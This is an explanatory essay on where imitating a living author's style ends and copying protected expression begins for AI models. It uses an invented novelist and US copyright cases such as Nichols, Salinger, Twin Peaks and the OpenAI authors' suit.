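# Imitating an Author's Style and Reproducing an Author's Expression: Where an AI Model Should Draw the Line

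## What can "write like this author" mean?

Developers train large language models on very large collections of writing, including novels, and people use the models to write fiction. Sometimes they ask for text that resembles the work of a particular writer, and many of those writers are alive and still selling books. Copyright generally leaves an author's style free for anyone to use but protects the works written in that style. Whether a model should agree to a request therefore depends on what would carry over from the author's books into the new text, which the words "write like this author" do not specify.

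Demand for machine-written fiction is large. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) drew on WildChat, an open collection of 4.8 million conversations between people and ChatGPT, and found that 10.8 percent of the prompts it classified asked for a story. That figure covers stories of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people name an author. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that fan fiction, meaning stories set in somebody else's fictional world, was a recurring type in the same collection. The most prolific fiction user there began a story set in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months.

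### Six requests in one phrase

An invented novelist makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Marit Ashdown is a living English writer whose best-known book, *The Weighbridge*, is about Connie Pask, a clerk who weighs lorries at a sugar-beet factory. Throughout one winter, Connie records her brother's loads as heavier than they are, so that the factory overpays him. The factory's chemist, Mr Dunmore, works this out from the sugar yields, but instead of reporting her, he asks for the same favour.

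A user who wants something "like Marit Ashdown" may want any of these:

1. A genre or period manner. "A gloomy English comedy about factory work" describes Ashdown's books and a good many other people's.
2. Her style on a new subject, such as the user's own divorce. This is the plainest kind of named-author request, and the kind that ChatGPT was refusing by late July 2026 for living and dead authors alike, as Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, reported.
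3. A new story with her characters. Connie Pask goes on holiday, or solves a murder.
4. A sequel, which takes up her plot where she left it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, complained of a real case to the US Copyright Office: somebody had already used AI to write the last two novels of George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*.
5. A reworked passage. The user pastes in a page of *The Weighbridge* and asks for it in the present tense, or in simpler English, or at half the length. The source text is in the prompt, so it makes no difference whether the model has ever stored the book.
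6. Text meant to pass as her own, for sale or for posting under her name.

The last of these can be word for word the same text as the divorce story. The differences are the user's plan for the text, which a model may have no way to detect, and the law that applies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, points to the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, which forbids sellers to pass their goods off as someone else's.

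### Four layers of resemblance

What the user asked for is one matter and what comes back is another. A text can resemble an earlier one in its exact words, in a sentence-by-sentence restatement, in its plot and characters, or in its style. *The Weighbridge* opens like this:

> Connie Pask wrote down nineteen tonnes. The lorry weighed seventeen. Her brother sat in the cab and did not look at her, which was how he said thank you. It had rained since Tuesday. Nobody had ever been hanged for beet.

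That 41-word passage shows all of Ashdown's habits. She writes short, flat sentences and puts in a number wherever one will fit. When she mentions the weather, she gives the day of the week. Her jokes come last, and nobody in the scene laughs at them. As in her other books, her subject is a drab workplace in a small town.

Now suppose that a model produces four texts. The ambassador text shares identical words with the passage and very little else:

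> The ambassador, whose gratitude had worn as thin over forty years of banquets as the gilding on his chairs, accepted the soprano's umbrella and did not look at her, which was how he said thank you to anyone whose name he had contrived to forget.

Thirteen words in a row, from "and did not look" to "thank you", are Ashdown's. Researchers call such a run verbatim overlap, and a simple program can find it. The people, the setting and the long, ornate sentence style are not taken from her, although the copied words include a little of her joke.

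The officialese text is a close paraphrase:

> Miss Pask entered a figure of nineteen tonnes in the book, although the vehicle on the plate came to only seventeen. From behind the wheel her sibling kept his eyes averted, this being his customary way of expressing gratitude. Wet weather had continued from the early part of the week. No court, after all, had yet sent anyone to the gallows over a root vegetable.

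The paraphrase never shares more than two consecutive words with the original. A check for copied strings would not flag it, but a reader comparing the two texts could match them point by point. None of Ashdown's manner remains, and her joke is lost around "root vegetable". The events are still there because nobody can restate sentences about a fraud without restating the fraud. Of the four layers, this is the only one that no example can isolate cleanly.

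The chemist text takes plot and character, which is non-literal copying:

> Oh, how the weighbridge trembled beneath him, that last grey morning of the season! Connie had cheated for her brother all winter, loving him, loathing him; and now Mr Dunmore, the chemist, soft-voiced as a curate, wished her to cheat for him as well.

No sentence here corresponds to one in the opening, and Ashdown would never use that exclamation mark. But the clerk, the brother, the false weights and the chemist who wants his share are the core of the book's story.

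Last comes the swimming-baths text, which has her style alone:

> The swimming baths opened at six. Mrs Oyelaran had been there since five. She owned one towel and two opinions and kept all three dry. On Thursday the boiler went. People swam anyway. It was cold, but they had paid.

It shares no two consecutive words with the passage and includes neither Connie nor a crime. A reader who knew Ashdown's work might still guess her name from it, but probably not from any of the other three texts.

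In practice, imitations mix these layers. A model that writes a Connie Pask sequel in Ashdown's style also takes her plot and characters, and may copy one of her sentences.

### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it, including the rights to copy and adapt it. These rights begin once the work exists in some fixed form, such as a manuscript or a computer file. They cover expression but not ideas. The US statute withholds protection from "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A clerk who cheats for a relative is an idea, so any novelist may use it. Ashdown's sentences are expression, and so, at some level of detail, are her plot and characters, including this particular clerk and her brother, and the chemist who discovers the cheating through the sugar yields and wants to join in.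 Nobody has found a formula for that level of detail. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their protected expression, and a work can meet that test without copying a single sentence.

Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* uses music to explain the difference between style and expression. Nobody owns grunge as a genre, but copyright protects Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit". The essay also notes that the two can be hard to separate, as when several comic-book artists each draw Spider-Man in a recognisable way. The U.S. Copyright Office takes much the same position on prose as on pictures. Copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work, but the output of an "in the style of" request can still infringe if it also takes protectible elements of a particular work.

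On that view, the swimming-baths text is the safest of the four, and the officialese and chemist texts carry the most risk. The ambassador text is the only one that a search for copied strings would flag, but it may well be lawful, since the thirteen copied words are a very small part of a novel.

A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, lists translations, dramatizations, abridgments, condensations and any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted." The copyright owner has the right to make or license such works. Most works requested under the fifth type above are derivative almost by definition, and a sequel that carries over enough of Ashdown's characters and story can be derivative too.

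Fair use may be a defence for a person who has copied protected expression in the United States. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) sets out the four factors that judges must weigh: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the original's market or value. The defendant has to prove fair use, and judges decide case by case.

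Fair use is a separate question for a model's output and for its training. The chemist text, if it infringes, needs its own defence. The swimming-baths text copies nothing and so needs no defence, but the training that made it possible may need one, because a developer who trains a model on *The Weighbridge* makes copies of the book, whatever the model later writes. Imitation of style can matter to whether that training is fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that the fourth fair use factor should include market dilution, the harm to authors when AI text floods their market with competing books that copy no particular work. It gives the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of human-written ones, and admits that the theory is "uncharted territory". Meta and others reply that the factor has only ever concerned substitutes for the specific work.

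### What training leaves in a model

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, a computer shows the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers call the first and largest round of training pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as the collected novels of Marit Ashdown. This differs from typing her name into a chat window. Researchers at Michigan, Stony Brook and Columbia compared the two approaches, and UMSI's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that the choice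 between them changed which texts expert readers preferred.

Through this procedure, a model can learn an author's sentences as well as the author's habits. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes on the point, explain that the patterns a model learns may be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between. English novelists' habit of putting the verb after the subject is a very abstract pattern, and Ashdown's liking for numbers is a narrower one. The most specific pattern is the passage itself. One example is the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the word "Colorless", the model assigned a probability of 20 percent to "green" as the next word and more than 90 percent to each word after that. General knowledge of English could not produce those probabilities, because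 hardly any other English text puts these words in this order.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, turned this observation into a measurement. They took 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product,

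p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each term is the chance that the model gives the correct token after everything before it. Products of this kind shrink fast. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 percent chance, p would come to only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted when p reached 0.1 percent, or roughly one success in a thousand tries, then moved ten characters along the book and tested again. *The Great Gatsby* alone yields about 27,000 such tests.

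Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and Cooper and colleagues got a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the first few words of its opening chapter. They distinguish memorization, the presence of a text inside the model, from extraction, getting the text out. Their figures come from models that simply continue a text. A commercial chatbot has had further training and usually has filters, so it may behave differently. The test also counts only exact matches, so it would miss output like the officialese text, however often a model produced it.

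Characters are even harder to trace to one stored passage. The law professor Matthew Sag uses the term "Snoopy problem" for the idea that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. A famous character can appear in thousands of reviews, summaries and fan stories in the training data, so a model can reproduce the character without having memorized any page of the original.

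The U.S. Copyright Office says memorization is more likely with larger models, repeated training on the same text and duplicates in the training data. A model is therefore more likely to memorize a widely copied bestseller than a little-known novel. But it can also memorize only part of a book. If *The Weighbridge* sold modestly but many quotation websites copied one line from its opening, "Nobody had ever been hanged for beet", a model might memorize that line and have only a vague impression of the rest. Someone who asks it for a divorce story in Ashdown's manner could then get five paragraphs based on Ashdown's general habits and one sentence copied from the book, and nothing on the screen would show which sentence was copied.

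## When does imitation without copied sentences infringe under US law?

Judging a paraphrase or a borrowed plot is harder than finding a copied sentence, and US courts do it in a set order. The author must first prove that the defendant copied from the work at all. The judge then sets aside whatever in the work nobody can own, and a judge or jury decides whether the remainder is substantially similar to the defendant's text. A defendant who loses at every stage can still plead fair use, for example by arguing that the text is a parody.

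### Proof of copying

If two novelists independently invent the same dishonest clerk, neither infringes, so an author who sues must show copying. Defendants seldom admit copying, so judges accept indirect proof. In *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd.*, Newman (1993) wrote for the federal appeals court in New York that an author can prove copying indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar.

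Access is rarely hard to show when the copier is an AI model. If the user pasted a page into the prompt, the model had access to that page. Otherwise, the book may be in the training data. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI accepts, for that motion only, that it trained some of its models on one or more books by a group of well-known novelists who sued it.

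The copier doesn't need to have seen the original, either. In the *Twin Peaks* case, the publisher of an unofficial guide to the television series objected that there was evidence of access only to the broadcasts, not to the scripts. Newman ruled that watching the broadcasts was equivalent to reading the scripts, because nearly all the scripts' protected expression appeared in the broadcasts. A model trained on a very full retelling of *The Weighbridge*, but never on the book itself, could be in much the same position. A judge would have to ask how much of Ashdown's expression the retelling preserved.

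Unintentional copying can also infringe. In 1976 a court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", even though it thought he had copied the tune subconsciously. Someone who publishes a model's text without knowing that it closely follows a novel is also liable, though their ignorance can reduce the damages.

Proof that a developer copied a book for training does not, however, make every later output an infringing copy. Bloomberg Government's *Sarah Silverman Ruling Shows ChatGPT Results, Not Inputs, Are Key* recounts how the comedian and other authors argued that they did not need to show any similarity between ChatGPT's answers and their books, because OpenAI had copied the books directly. The judge dismissed that claim. Even if Ashdown could prove that a model trained on her novel, she would still have to compare the novel with the model's output.

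### Hand's ladder

Before comparing the works, the judge sets aside their ideas, which section 102(b) of the copyright statute leaves free for everyone to use. Ideas are hard to separate from their expression, and American lawyers still start from *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (Hand, 1930), an opinion by Learned Hand, an appeals judge in New York. The playwright Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit comedy in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl. Both fathers are furious, but they make peace a year later over twin grandchildren. Universal then released *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film in which the daughter of a Jewish family secretly marries the son of the Irish family next door, and their fathers also quarrel and make peace.

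Hand first refused to limit copyright to the literal text, since a plagiarist could then escape by trivial changes. But once a judge looks past the words, there is no obvious place to stop. Any story fits a whole series of descriptions, each more general than the last, "as more and more of the incident is left out". Lawyers usually picture the series as a ladder. Here is *The Weighbridge*, starting from the opening passage and climbing:

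1. "Connie Pask wrote down nineteen tonnes. The lorry weighed seventeen," and so on, in Ashdown's own words.
2. A clerk called Connie enters nineteen tonnes for a lorry that weighs seventeen. Her brother, at the wheel, thanks her by not looking at her. It has rained for days, and nobody hangs for beet.
3. All winter, a clerk at a sugar-beet factory overstates the weight of her brother's loads. The factory's chemist works it out from the sugar yields and, instead of reporting her, asks for the same favour.
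4. A clerk cheats her employer to help a relative, and a colleague who finds out wants a share.
5. One small dishonesty leads to a larger one.
6. A novel about a weighbridge.

Copyright clearly covers the first version but not the last two. Protection ends somewhere between them, because otherwise Ashdown could stop other people from using her ideas. Hand wrote of that point, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He still thought judges had to draw a line in each case, even if it looked arbitrary.

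Judge Hand found *Nichols* an easy case. The two works shared only the quarrel between the fathers, the marriage, the grandchildren and the reconciliation, which together are about as general as the colleague who wants a share. Nichols could no more copyright that plot than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*. By the same reasoning, another novelist could write about a bank clerk who falsifies the accounts for her cousin until the auditor demands a share. The chemist who detects the fraud from the sugar yields is more specific, and a novelist who used him, the beet lorries and the cheating sister in the same order would run a much greater risk of infringing.

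Copyright treats characters similarly. Hand wrote that if *Twelfth Night* were still in copyright, a playwright who imitated the steward Malvolio closely enough might infringe, but any playwright could write a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress. The less an author has developed a character, the less there is to protect. Anyone can write about a nameless clerk with a guilty conscience, but a character developed over three hundred pages, like Connie Pask, is probably protected.

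Nichols also supplied a chart listing the emotions of the four main characters, such as love, anger and anxiety, to show how well the two casts matched. Hand thought the labels were far too general to be useful. One father was angry about religion and the other about something else, so listing "anger" for both did not show that the characters were alike.

Each step up this ladder leaves out more of the story's events. Ashdown's flat sentences and late jokes are style rather than events, so they don't appear on any step. The swimming-baths text first matches *The Weighbridge* somewhere near "a novel about work in a small town", a description that fits plenty of other novels.

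Copyright doesn't protect stock elements, just as it doesn't protect ideas. Lawyers call some of these elements *scènes à faire*, scenes that a subject more or less requires. A factory novel will have a canteen and a foreman, so Ashdown can't object when someone else's has them too. But an incident doesn't become stock merely because somebody used it before. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, a film studio filled the court record with earlier examples of the same dramatic devices. Hand (1936) answered that a copyrighted work has to be original but, unlike a patented invention, does not have to be new, so earlier works make no difference if the author didn't use them. He ruled for the playwrights, although their play and the film both drew on a real Scottish murder trial, which anyone was free to dramatise.

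### Two ways to compare

Each federal appeals court has its own version of the final comparison. The two that matter most for AI text come from the circuits that cover New York, where the big publishers are, and California, where most of the big AI companies are.

Courts in New York use the ordinary-observer test. Willett, in *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, explains that the average lay reader must be likely to overlook the differences and conclude that one work was copied from the other. For works that mix protected and unprotected material, as novels do, judges use a stricter form in which a "more discerning observer" compares only the protected elements. Both forms involve a single comparison based on a reader's impression. Hand favored relying on that impression in *Nichols*, where he complained about the expert witnesses and hoped that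 courts would exclude them from such cases altogether.

California judges compare the works using two tests, and the author has to satisfy both. In the extrinsic test, which is objective, the judge filters out the unprotected material and then compares specific features such as plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and the order of events. Experts may testify about these features. If the similarities are too slight, the judge can end the case there. Otherwise, the jury normally applies the intrinsic test, which is subjective, and decides whether an ordinary reader would find the two works similar in their total concept and feel.

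A defendant in California can therefore win on the itemised list without a jury reading either text, or lose on the list and still win because the two texts read differently. New York judges can also dismiss a weak claim early, after reading both works themselves, but they have no separate list to go through. Both approaches leave some room for an author's manner to count, because "mood", "pace" and "feel" are all close to style. This is one reason scholars disagree about how freely a style can be imitated.

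### Salinger's letters

The clearest ruling on close paraphrase concerns a biography of J.D. Salinger, the author of *The Catcher in the Rye*. Ian Hamilton wrote it for Random House against Salinger's wishes, relying heavily on Salinger's letters, which friends had given to university libraries. When Salinger objected to the quotations, Hamilton replaced most of them with paraphrases, leaving just over 200 quoted words. Salinger then sued, citing 59 passages.

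In *Salinger v. Random House, Inc.*, the trial judge counted about thirty uses of a word, a phrase or an image, and thought this was too little to do any harm. The appeals court disagreed, mainly because it also counted paraphrases. By that count, it found that Hamilton had taken at least a third of 17 letters and at least a tenth of 42 (Newman, 1987). Quotations or paraphrases appeared on about 40 percent of the book's 192 pages.

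Salinger had written that Wendell Willkie, a presidential candidate in 1940, looked like "a guy who makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him". His biographer, Hamilton, changed this to a "fellow who makes his wife keep an album of his press cuttings". Salinger's lawyers asked Hamilton why he hadn't just reported that Salinger thought Willkie was vain. Hamilton said that this would have been "laborious, pedestrian". Judge Newman replied, in effect, that Hamilton would have to accept a pedestrian sentence. A biographer may report any fact in a letter, but copyright protects the letter writer's vivid way of expressing it.

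Newman also held that a paraphrase takes the author's expression if it follows a creative sequence of thoughts, choices and emphases from start to finish, even if parts of that sequence are clichés. This mattered because many of the phrases in the letters were commonplace, and nobody can own a commonplace phrase.

The court also rejected Hamilton's fair use defence, giving great weight to the fact that the letters were unpublished. That matters less now, because Congress amended the statute in 1992 to make clear that unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use, and a published novel like *The Weighbridge* never had the extra protection. The holding that paraphrase counts as taking does not depend on whether the work was published. The letters were also short, and a paragraph that amounts to a third of a letter would be a tiny fraction of a novel.

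### A guide to *Twin Peaks*

Retelling a plot can infringe even when the wording is new. In 1990, Publications International published *Welcome to Twin Peaks*, an unofficial 128-page guide to the first eight episodes of the series. The book had chapters on the cast, the music and the director, and another chapter retold the episodes over 46 pages. The publisher admitted that the book contained 89 lines of the show's dialogue.

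The trial judge decided the case on the dialogue alone. Newman agreed that the 89 copied lines were enough, but added that the plot chapter would probably have infringed even without them, because it included every twist and character development in the same order as the scripts. He called this "comprehensive nonliteral similarity" and the copied lines "fragmented literal similarity". Either kind of similarity can therefore support a finding of infringement on its own.

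A summary can infringe by retelling too much of the plot. Newman reviewed how courts had treated abridgments. Some English judges in the eighteenth century suggested that a genuine abridgment was always fair, but US law no longer allows that, since an abridgment is now a derivative work. In contrast, the summaries in a 1911 book of opera stories gave only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial idea of the plot", and the judge in that case refused to stop the book. Most summaries that people request from a chatbot fall in the wide range between a review's two-paragraph outline, which is safe, and 46 pages of incident, which are not.

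The guide also had a respectable claim to fair use as commentary on a popular show. Newman accepted this, and said that a piece about a soap opera deserves the defence as much as one about *Masterpiece Theater*. But the plot chapter went far beyond what any comment needed. It could also cost the producers money, because someone who had missed an episode might read the chapter instead of renting the tape, and the producers had already licensed two *Twin Peaks* books of their own. But he thought the question of market harm was fairly close.

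### Dr. Seuss and the parody defence

*The Cat NOT in the Hat! A Parody by Dr. Juice* told the story of the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the manner of Dr. Seuss, with rhymes and drawings to match. The IP Law Blog's *Dr. Seuss and Fair Use* (2019) quotes the opening: "A happy town / Inside L.A. / Where rich folks play / The day away." The company that owns the Seuss copyrights sued before the book came out. There were many similarities for it to point to, the rhyme scheme among them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Dr. Seuss Enters., LP v. Penguin Books USA, Inc.*

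Style alone did not infringe in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. Penguin Books USA, Inc.* IPWatchdog's *20 years after 'The Cat Not in the Hat'* (2017) reports that the trial judge found only two infringing elements, the Cat's stovepipe hat and an illustration on the back cover, and not the verse. The injunction nevertheless covered the entire book, and the appeals court upheld it (O'Scannlain, 1997). The publishers were responsible for that outcome because they had continued production after the lawsuit began.

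Their main defence was parody. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1994, in a dispute over the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that a commercial parody can be fair use. A parodist has to borrow from the original to make fun of it, but a satirist who uses a famous work to make fun of something else could have done so without that work, and needs a stronger justification for borrowing it. The Dr. Juice book made fun of the Simpson trial. The appeals judges saw no criticism of *The Cat in the Hat* in it and didn't believe the publishers' later claims that there was some.

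The same appeals court relied on the same distinction to reject fair use again in a later Seuss case. Loeb & Loeb's *Dr. Seuss Enterprises L.P. v. ComicMix LLC* (2020) describes the book at issue, *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, which features Captain Kirk and his *Star Trek* crew, as deliberately evoking a Seuss title, story and illustrations.

A parody that ridicules a book so well that nobody buys it can still be fair use, because copyright protects against substitutes, not mockery. The target of the joke matters more than what the user calls the request. If someone asks a model for "a Marit Ashdown parody about my boss", the joke is on the boss, so this is legally satire. If the text imitates only Ashdown's style, it needs no defence. If it includes Ashdown's character Connie Pask, the user would have to show that some of the joke was on Ashdown.

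### ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin

On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan applied these older rulings to text from a chatbot. Authors including George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult were suing OpenAI, which had asked him to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their books. OpenAI argued that the answers were not substantially similar to anything in the books.

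The judge relied on two of the examples the authors had submitted, which Willett identifies as a summary of Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, from the same series. MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* reports that the complaint also mentioned an outline for a prequel, which ChatGPT had titled "A Dawn of Direwolves".

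Stein used the stricter New York test and added that the ordinary one would have produced the same result. The summary was less complete than the *Twin Peaks* chapter because it left out many of the twists in a very long novel, but he still saw it as an attempt to condense the central protected elements. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes him saying that it conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He reached a similar conclusion about the sequel outline because it reused Martin's setting, plot and characters.

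Six months earlier, Stein had ruled the other way on summaries of newspaper articles, and OpenAI relied on that ruling. He distinguished it in a footnote. The news summaries repeated facts, which nobody owns, and differed from the articles "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure". The events in a novel are the novelist's invention, not facts of that kind. Summaries of a council meeting and a fantasy novel can therefore have quite different legal positions, even if both are 500 words long.

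On a motion to dismiss, Perkins Coie's *Recent Rulings in AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2024) explains, a judge must accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true and draw every reasonable inference in their favour. The judge decides only whether the claim is plausible enough to continue. Stein therefore concluded only that a reasonable jury *could* find the outputs substantially similar to the protected works. Willett overstates this by writing that the court found that OpenAI had copied protected works and that the outputs were substantially similar. Stein expressly took no view on fair use, and he didn't rule on every example. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), most of the other outputs were much less detailed than the two he discussed, and he saw no need to address them. It is still unsettled whether a short,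 ordinary ChatGPT summary of a novel infringes.

A second New York ruling followed in November 2025, in a case news publishers brought against the AI company Cohere. The judge let claims over summaries proceed as well as claims over copied text. She also addressed liability for users' infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that a company can be liable if it knows or has reason to know of the infringement. A vague awareness that some users might infringe is not enough, but the publishers had supplied 75 examples. This, too, was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

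On 4 September 2026, both sides in the OpenAI case asked Stein to decide it without a trial, OpenAI in the brief already mentioned and the authors in a motion announced by the Authors Guild (2026). He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. The main issue is whether training was fair use. Two California judges have already ruled that some such training was, but neither case included a claim over outputs, so their decisions give little help in deciding whether a plot summary infringes.

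OpenAI says that its models almost never reproduce the authors' books. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for passages from 212 books and found 14, or 0.00007 percent. Twelve of them were no longer than 32 words. The authors' expert tried more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave a model a passage and told it to continue, and the longest run he got was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. These results are good evidence that ordinary users seldom receive copied text. But both experts looked only for verbatim or near-verbatim text, so their searches would not have counted the summary and the outline that got the authors past the motion to dismiss.

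OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can already read free online, and that they have cost the authors nothing. That may be right about the market, but it doesn't settle whether a detailed summary takes protected expression, since nobody has tested most of the free summaries in court either. Under the reasoning in the *Twin Peaks* case, much would depend on how detailed a summary is and whether a reader might use it in place of the book.

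### The four texts under these tests

We can now apply the same steps to the four texts from Ashdown's imaginary case. We assume that the model trained on *The Weighbridge*, so access is not in dispute.

The **ambassador text** would make copying very easy to prove, because the thirteen words it shares with Ashdown's writing are unlikely to be a coincidence. Substantial similarity would be harder to prove, because she would be relying on fragmented literal similarity alone, and thirteen words are far less than 89 lines of dialogue. Courts also consider the quality of what a defendant took, and these words are good, but she would still probably lose.

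The **officialese text** applies Hamilton's method to fiction. It follows Ashdown's passage sentence by sentence, which Newman treated as taking expression. Ashdown has a stronger case than Salinger in one respect, because Hamilton could have reported the facts in the letters in his own way, while *The Weighbridge* has no facts to report. Ashdown invented all of it, including the nineteen tonnes. However, a court might well regard one reworked paragraph of a novel as too little to matter. A user who pasted in the whole book page by page and had the model rewrite it would end up with an unauthorised derivative work, even if none of its sentences matched Ashdown's.

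The change in style would help the defendant a little. A California jury might find that stiff, humourless prose doesn't feel like Ashdown, and Stein did count differences of style when he rejected the claim over news summaries. But Hamilton lost even though his paraphrases were also duller than Salinger's letters.

Whether the **chemist text** infringes depends on how much further the story goes. The text names Connie and Mr Dunmore and gives the book's central situation, so it is much more specific than "a colleague wants a share" on Hand's ladder, but it leaves out the sugar yields and nearly all the incidents. If the user writes only these two sentences, they are close to the opera summaries of 1911 and probably lawful. If they open a novel that retells Ashdown's plot or continues it with her characters, they would belong with the *Twin Peaks* guide and Martin's sequel outline. The user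 might plead parody, since the gushing tone ("loving him, loathing him") could pass for a joke about how little Ashdown's characters ever admit to feeling. That plea would be more convincing if the rest of the text continued the joke.

A claim that the **swimming-baths text** infringes would fail when the court compared the text with the novel. A New York judge would consider only the novel's protected elements and find none of them in the text. A California judge might find the mood and pace similar, but the plot, characters and setting are different and the story involves no fraud, so the judge would very likely end the case before it reached a jury.

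## Can a style itself be protected expression?

The swimming-baths text is safe only if Ashdown has no claim to her style, and the usual view is that she has none. In 2025 a California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled on a lawsuit that a group of writers had brought against Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The writers complained that Llama would imitate their styles on request. Chhabria replied that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is" (quoted in Buccafusco, 2025, *Copyrighting Style*).

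Writers express themselves partly through style, which makes the question difficult. Ashdown tells her stories through short sentences and late jokes, and copyright is supposed to protect how a story is told. Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke, finds American judges about evenly split on whether style counts as expression.

Judges who decline to protect style often rely on *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court decision. The Court explained that someone who writes a book on perspective gets no exclusive right to draw in perspective, even if nobody had drawn that way before. In 1972 a trial judge applied similar reasoning to Picasso, saying that any artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner as long as the picture doesn't copy Picasso's too closely. If a prose style is a technique of this kind, anyone may write in it.

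### A view of Manhattan and two paintings of cardinals

The best-known ruling on the other side is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987). Saul Steinberg's famous *New Yorker* cover shows the world as a self-centred New Yorker might see it. Manhattan fills the foreground, the rest of the United States is a beige rectangle beyond the Hudson, and China, Japan and Russia are small shapes on the horizon. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* applied the same joke to the view in the opposite direction, with the film's characters in front of landmarks Steinberg had not drawn.

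Judge Stanton ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He accepted that anyone could draw a map showing a short-sighted view of the world. But he gave weight to the "sketchy, whimsical style", which he recognised as Steinberg's, and wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". He also listed specific similarities, including the spiky lettering, the blue wash for the sky and the red band along the horizon.

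Lawyers often quote that sentence about style, but the poster copied much more than style. Like Steinberg's drawing, it showed about four blocks of Manhattan in detail, then a river, then the rest of the world drawn much smaller. Stanton therefore did not have to decide whether Steinberg could have stopped someone from drawing a different subject, such as a post office, in the same style.

Albert Earl Gilbert painted "Cardinals on Apple Blossom" and gave up the copyright. When he later painted cardinals again, the new owner of the first picture claimed infringement. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Franklin Mint Corp. v. National Wildlife Art Exchange, Inc.* (1978). It reasoned that a realistic painter of birds has to get the plumage and posture right, which leaves little room for choice, so the copyright in such a picture is weak. It thought viewers could more easily separate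 the subject from the artist's treatment of it in the work of a painter like Monet.

In *Elements of Style*, an article about image generators, Sobel (2024) objects that the bird pictures were highly stylised too, since no living cardinal is shadowless, motionless and set against pure white. Viewers overlook those choices because they are used to them. On Sobel's reading, the judges were in effect saying that a style has a better claim to protection when people notice it as a style. That would favour Ashdown over a thriller writer whose style readers don't notice. However, the remark about Monet was not part of the ruling, because the case was about pictures of cardinals.

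Other artists have been less successful in court than Steinberg. In 2016 the painter Maya Hayuk argued that Starbucks advertisements had taken the "core" of her work, overlapping rays and shapes in bright colours. The judge called this a set of concepts or methods that she could not own. Weld (2025), in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*, reported a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make derivative covers from art he had created for books by the novelist Sandra Brown. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An artist who alleges that a publisher used AI still faces the ordinary comparison of one work with another.

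### Why judges treat prose differently

Judges say texts are easier to break into parts than pictures. The federal appeals court that covers California uses its extrinsic test to compare stories element by element, but it has admitted that art and music don't break down into five or six parts. Jon Newman, the judge in the *Salinger* and *Twin Peaks* cases, wrote that a court can't separate a picture into layers as it can a text, because artists make pictures for viewers to take in all at once. Lewis Kaplan, a trial judge in New York, argued that the distinction between idea and expression is meaningless for photographs.

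If a judge can't itemise a picture, they have to rely mostly on its overall impression, and style makes up much of that impression. A novel has many elements besides style that a judge can list and compare.

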